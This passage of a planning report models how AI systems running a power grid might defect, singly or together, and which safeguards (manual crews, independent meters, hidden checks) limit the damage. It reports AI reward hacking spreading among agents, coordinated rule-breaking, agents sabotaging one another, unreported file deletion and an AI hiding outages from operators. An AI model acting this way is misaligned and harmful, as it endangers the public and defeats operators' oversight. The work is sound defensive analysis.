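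The case is good evidence that valid access to ordinary controls is enough to cause a blackout. An outsider has to work for that access, and E-ISAC and SANS think the intruders could have spent six months or more inside the networks learning how they operated. An embedded AI has the access and the knowledge from the start. The recovery is weaker evidence that defenders could respond to such an AI, since these were distribution companies on a grid that otherwise kept running, and the intruders could not influence where repair crews went.

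CISA advises companies to plan for a control system that is "actively working counter to the safe operation of the process". The agency was writing about human intruders, but the advice also applies when the attacker is the AI system running the network.

### What manual fallback needs

Manual fallback depends first on having enough people. Suppose an AI trips all five substations at once on the five-substation grid, where the loads are 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20 megawatts. Each crew needs an hour per substation to get there and close the breakers by hand. The table gives the energy, in megawatt-hours, that customers lose before all the power is back.

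| Crews | Largest substations first | Smallest substations first |
|---|---|---|
| One | 700 | 1,100 |
| Two | 440 | 640 |
| Five | 300 | 300 |

As with the burnt-out transformer in the previous section, an interdiction model captures these differences only if it measures how long the outage lasts.

These figures assume that a substation stays on after the crew leaves, which requires a local switch that makes its breakers ignore remote commands. Without that switch, an AI that still has access can open the breakers again once the crew leaves. One crew could then keep only one substation on, and at least 200 megawatts of load would stay off until somebody revoked the AI's access.

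Crews also need to know where to go. If the AI runs the system that assigns them, it can send a single crew to the smallest substation first, and customers would lose an extra 400 megawatt-hours. A printed list of substations by size would prevent that. Crews would also need radios or telephones that work without the utility's network and its backup power, given what happened in Ukraine.

The Ukrainian companies still had people who could run substations by hand. Their recovery doesn't show how many utilities could do the same in 2026, and staff get less practice when a utility gives routine switching to an AI. CISA recommends that companies practice their contingency plans as well as write them. A planner could base the attack model's numbers on such an exercise, counting only the crews who turned up and the breakers they closed.

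### When the AI also carries out the response

In almost all research on false data, the operator still controls the equipment. The attacker deceives the operator into giving the wrong orders, so better measurements lead to better orders. Huang and colleagues mention that an attacker could instead tamper with the control centre's commands, but they leave that to other research.

For an embedded AI, the difference determines which defence works. When the largest station in the invented town is down, the town sheds 10 megawatts of load if somebody turns up the other two stations, and 50 if nobody does. The table compares an AI that only reports the measurements with one that also runs the stations.

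| What the AI controls | No safeguards | Independent meters | Independent meters, and crews who can take over the two smaller stations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurements only | 50 MW | 10 MW | 10 MW |
| Measurements and all three stations | 100 MW | 100 MW | 10 MW |

In the top row, independent meters reveal the outage the AI is hiding, and the operators turn up the other stations. In the bottom row, the case the extended formula describes, the AI shuts down every station. The meters show the operators exactly what is wrong, but their orders go to the same AI that shut the stations down.

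The meters are still worth having in the bottom row. The crews could notice and respond to a total blackout without them, but if the AI reports normal temperatures, the crews have no reason to leave the depot for slow harm such as the overheated transformer in the third view. Reading the AI's reasoning is not a reliable substitute for a thermometer, because a model can act on reasoning it never writes down.

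## Whether many AI systems would act at the same time

Independent meters and spare crews work best when only a few AI systems are hostile. The five-substation grid loses 100 megawatts if one of its three AI models defects and 300 if all three do. A planner therefore needs a rough estimate of how likely several AI systems are to act against their operators at the same time (joint defection), whether or not they communicate.

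### Christiano's argument

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes how many AI systems could come to act at the same time. Training keeps whichever systems score well. A system that wanted influence for its own sake would also score well, because good performance earns people's trust. Such systems would behave well for as long as doing so helped them gain influence. But as people automate more of society, it may reach a point where it could not recover if many automated systems failed together. Influence-seeking systems would then have less reason to behave well, and their incentives would all change at about the same time.

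Christiano expects the breakdown to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, when recovery first becomes impossible. It might spread as a cascade, in which a few systems misbehave in response to a local shock and make the disturbance worse. This pushes other systems into conditions unlike those they were trained for, and they begin to fail too.

Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. Shared training would strengthen the argument but isn't required for it. Copies would probably make the same judgment about when to act and fail in the same unfamiliar conditions.

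The point about incentives seems weaker for a single utility that can restore power by hand, as the Ukrainian companies did within hours. Manual fallback might make an attack less likely as well as less damaging. Manual fallback does less to prevent a cascade, which can happen without any system seeking influence.

Suppose five unrelated AI systems run the five substations, and a storm confuses the one at the 20-megawatt substation, which trips it. Each of the others works properly until the grid has lost a certain amount of load: 20 megawatts for the system at the 40-megawatt substation, then 60, 120 and 200 for the systems at the larger ones. All five substations go down in turn, although the systems have nothing in common. If the system at the 40-megawatt substation could cope with the loss of 30 megawatts, the damage would stop at 20. (Game theorists study the spread of behaviour through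 a network in contagion games.)

Apart from cascades, AI systems might defect together because one event triggers a flaw they share, because they imitate one another, or because they deliberately coordinate.

### Shared flaws

Dividing control of a grid among models from different makers helps only if those models fail independently. Software engineers once relied on a similar assumption when they had separate teams write versions of a critical program, ran all the versions at once, and took the majority answer.

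Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before the experiment began. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a trusted program.

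The versions were very reliable on their own. Six never failed, and the worst failed in just under 1 percent of tests. But two or more versions failed together in 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. In two tests, eight versions failed at once. One version from Virginia failed 323 tests, and a version from California failed all of them too.

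About half of the faults affected more than one version. For example, four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles. This is true in exact arithmetic but not at a computer's limited precision. Like Littlewood and Strigini, Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone.

They caution that the result applies to one small program and may not extend to others. Separate versions can still be useful, since joint failures were rare, but the result undermines the practice of multiplying the individual failure rates to estimate how often all the versions fail together.

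Language models also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random picks. Models from the same company agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even from different companies, which makes it harder for a utility to find several good models with different weaknesses.

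Two models can choose the same wrong answer more often than random picks would predict because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Tieman and Markou (2026) correct for this in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. For each pair among 38 models, they use the other 36 to estimate how attractive each question's wrong answers are. They also measure how differently the two models write by using a compression program to find patterns their texts share. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, shared error averaged 0.17 for pairs with the most similar writing and 0.09 for pairs with the least similar.

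Choosing dissimilar models might therefore help, but even the least similar pairs shared more errors than chance would explain. For a grid, the uncorrected figure may matter more, because a situation that misleads every model would make all the substations go wrong together, whether or not the models are unusually alike.

Taking a vote among models doesn't solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. The best single model answered 90.5 percent of questions correctly, but a majority vote of 15 models got only 84.3 percent right. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, so the vote missed a correct answer that at least one model had given on about 14 percent of them.

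These studies measure mistakes in exams, and models that share mistakes about the law may not share a tendency to attack their operators. But even a small overlap would matter, because the one-in-a-trillion chance that all three models on the five-substation grid defect in the same year assumes that they are independent. If a tenth of each model's 1-in-10,000 risk comes from a cause that affects all three, the chance rises to about one in 100,000, which is ten million times higher.

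### Imitation

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied how reward hacking spreads among AI agents in 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to suit particular tests. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the faulty test.

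Agents working alone cheated 7 percent of the time. In teams that could see one another's earlier work, 94 percent of agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted also cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who had seen only honest work. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34 percent of agents still cheated after seeing one.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the code of six neighbours. One planted agent in each network always cheated. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 percent to 30 percent over the next three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. Some of this gap may come from problems that were easier to cheat on, which would produce both more cheaters and more agents with cheating neighbours. The same could be true of the teams.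 Vaid avoided that difficulty in another experiment by varying the number of accepted cheats in the record. Going from no accepted cheats to one raised cheating from 44 to 96 percent for the model used in most of the experiments.

The habit did not carry over to a second problem, on which all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted.

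Cheating has also started and spread without a planted example. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents worked on 71 open mathematical problems. One agent found a flaw in the automatic checker, and the trick for exploiting it spread through a shared library of accepted work, although other agents later objected. Only a minority of the agents cheated, but that was enough to corrupt the result. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the group had "solved" all 34 remaining problems less than an hour and a half after it started.

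On a grid, the equivalent of a shared library might be a log where AI systems read about one another's switching decisions. If one system takes a forbidden shortcut and the log marks it as successful, the others may copy it. Vaid recommends marking code as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and a utility could similarly mark a decision as approved only after it passes a check the AI systems can't see. Early warnings may also help. In Vaid's networks, cheating was at 12 percent after three rounds when honest agents gave warnings, compared with 30 percent without them. In the team experiments, warnings had much less effect once a cheat had been recorded as accepted.

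### Deliberate coordination

The clearest case of AI agents working together against the rules is the break-in at Hugging Face. Roughly 700 of OpenAI's agents eventually joined the attack, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). One agent handed out jobs, and some agents risked their own chance of success to help the group. METR's independent investigation (2026) also describes agents finding an unsanctioned message board and joining in.

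Anderson (2026) reports in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that some agents justified continuing by pointing out that their peers were doing the same. But an agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat, so the group may have recruited few agents that would otherwise have behaved. OpenAI had also turned off its monitoring for these tests and was using models with weakened safeguards.

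OpenAI believes one cause was training agents to work under a coordinating agent, which made them more likely to defer to others. A utility that wants one AI system to direct many subordinate ones may get systems with the same tendency.

Anderson distinguishes deliberate plots from cases where agents go wrong together because of something they read or an environment they share. He considers these cases less dangerous but easier to underestimate, because they can happen even when a safety argument has ruled out long-term secret goals.

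### From cheating to sabotage

Cheating on a task differs from sabotage because an agent that cheats is usually trying to get credit for the work, and it would get no credit for blacking out a town. The agents may not think they are doing anything wrong. AISI found that models, when asked about their own attempted cheating, called it wrong less than half the time and often described it as allowed, perhaps through genuine misunderstanding.

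There are still reasons to take cheating seriously. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) quotes the view that such behaviour is a warning about higher-stakes settings. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports more direct evidence from an August 2026 Anthropic study, which found that models that learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave in more serious ways.

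An AI agent can also do damage by taking a shortcut, without intending harm. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a test in which an agent had to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

Something similar could happen on a grid. If a utility scores its AI systems on how few overload alarms they raise, a system might learn to suppress them. If its copies did the same, the control room would lose these warnings across the network. In the threshold models, those copies count as lying nodes, whatever their motive. The cheating studies are therefore reasonable evidence that many AI systems could give false reports at the same time, but much weaker evidence that they would cut off the power at the same time.

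### Differences between models

AI models cheated at different rates in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which suggests that AI systems don't all behave alike. The tracker, which the security startup launched in December 2026, tested 20 models for reward hacking in 25 scenarios. Faisal reports that it ran each variant five times. The table gives the share of runs in which agents cheated for some of the models.

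| Model | Maker | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Google's models alone range from 8.0 to 62.8 percent, so models from the same company do not necessarily behave alike. The spread was much narrower when AISI tested five OpenAI and Anthropic models on cybersecurity tasks. All five tried to cheat, in 7.8 to 14.1 percent of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

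These rates limit how often two models can cheat in the same test, because both can't cheat more often than the one that cheats less. GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash, for example, would both cheat in at most 0.8 percent of Gray Swan's scenarios. Average rates are little help in estimating how far below that limit the real figure would be, since two models that each cheat 8 percent of the time might do so in the same scenarios or in completely different ones.

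The rate at which a model misbehaves in tests is not enough to predict how often many copies of it would misbehave at once. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of tests, and a utility runs copies of it at forty substations. If each copy misbehaves independently, about four do so at any one time. The chance that 14 or more do, which is too many to guarantee agreement with unsigned messages, is about one in 54,000. But the 10 percent might instead come from particular situations in which every copy misbehaves. In that case, if all forty substations face the same situation, the chance that all the copies misbehave together is one in ten.

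The test report would show the same 10 percent in either case. To tell the two cases apart, the utility would have to run many copies of the AI system through the same situation and count how many misbehave together.

### Copies without a common signal

Even if all the copies are willing to attack, they might fail to do so together. They run different substations, receive different readings, and may be unable to communicate. If one copy attacks too early, it exposes the others.

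Suppose five copies on the five-substation grid each decide to trip their own substation at a random moment during the same day, and the staff can shut out all five within an hour of the first trip. On average, 1.2 substations go down and 72.5 megawatts are lost, compared with 300 megawatts if all five act at once. Uncoordinated timing protects this grid better than splitting it among three models, provided that the staff recognise the first trip as an attack and shut out every copy.

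Copies with different tasks can also come into conflict. Anderson describes an Anthropic experiment in which Claude agents had to convert the same codebase into different programming languages. The agents tried to shut one another down, and some escalated to sabotage. Anthropic says it is still very uncertain about how agents interact at scale. On a grid, one copy might have to keep generation cheap while another has to keep reserves high, and they could compete for control of the same power stations. Such a conflict would hinder a joint attack, but it could also cause an outage by itself.

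A utility shouldn't rely too heavily on copies of an AI system being unable to signal each other. Copies on separate networks still share the date, the weather and the daily peak in demand, and a storm or a software update can reach all of them at once. The same event could lead each copy to the same decision without any communication. Separating their networks therefore protects more against imitation and deliberate coordination than against a shared flaw.

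### Groups as the unit of attack

A grid can have far fewer independent parts than devices, as Europe's solar inverters show. According to the 2025 industry estimate, compromising 3 gigawatts of inverter capacity could seriously affect the European grid. That is equivalent to 300,000 rooftop systems of 10 kilowatts each. Breaking into them one by one would be an enormous task, but any one of the dozen or so large manufacturers could cause the same loss with a single faulty update.

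The interdiction model can treat AI systems the same way. Let v_g equal 1 if group g defects, where a group is a set of nodes likely to defect together, and let g(k) be the group that runs asset k. Then:

`x_k ≤ v_g(k)` and `Σ v_g ≤ G`

Another extension of the published models brings back an attack budget, G, which now counts groups of AI systems instead of squads of terrorists. Once a group attacks one asset in its access set, it can attack the rest without using more of the budget.

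The answer depends on grouping the systems correctly. Suppose a utility buys five AI products from five vendors and gives each one a substation. Treating each product as its own group, it expects to lose at most 100 megawatts if one group defects. But the products at the 100-, 60- and 20-megawatt substations share one base model, and the other two share another. If products with the same base model defect together, the worst single group can cut off 180 megawatts. Swapping the products at the 20- and 40-megawatt substations would raise that to 200, while swapping those at the 60- and 40-megawatt substations would lower it to 160, the lowest possible with two groups.

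No published study has measured how large such groups are for AI systems that run infrastructure. Shared exam errors, copied cheats and the Hugging Face attack are only indirect evidence because they come from tasks unlike running a grid. Until there is better evidence, a cautious planner would put all copies of a model and any products built on it in one group, then check how much the worst case changes if that group also includes models from different makers.
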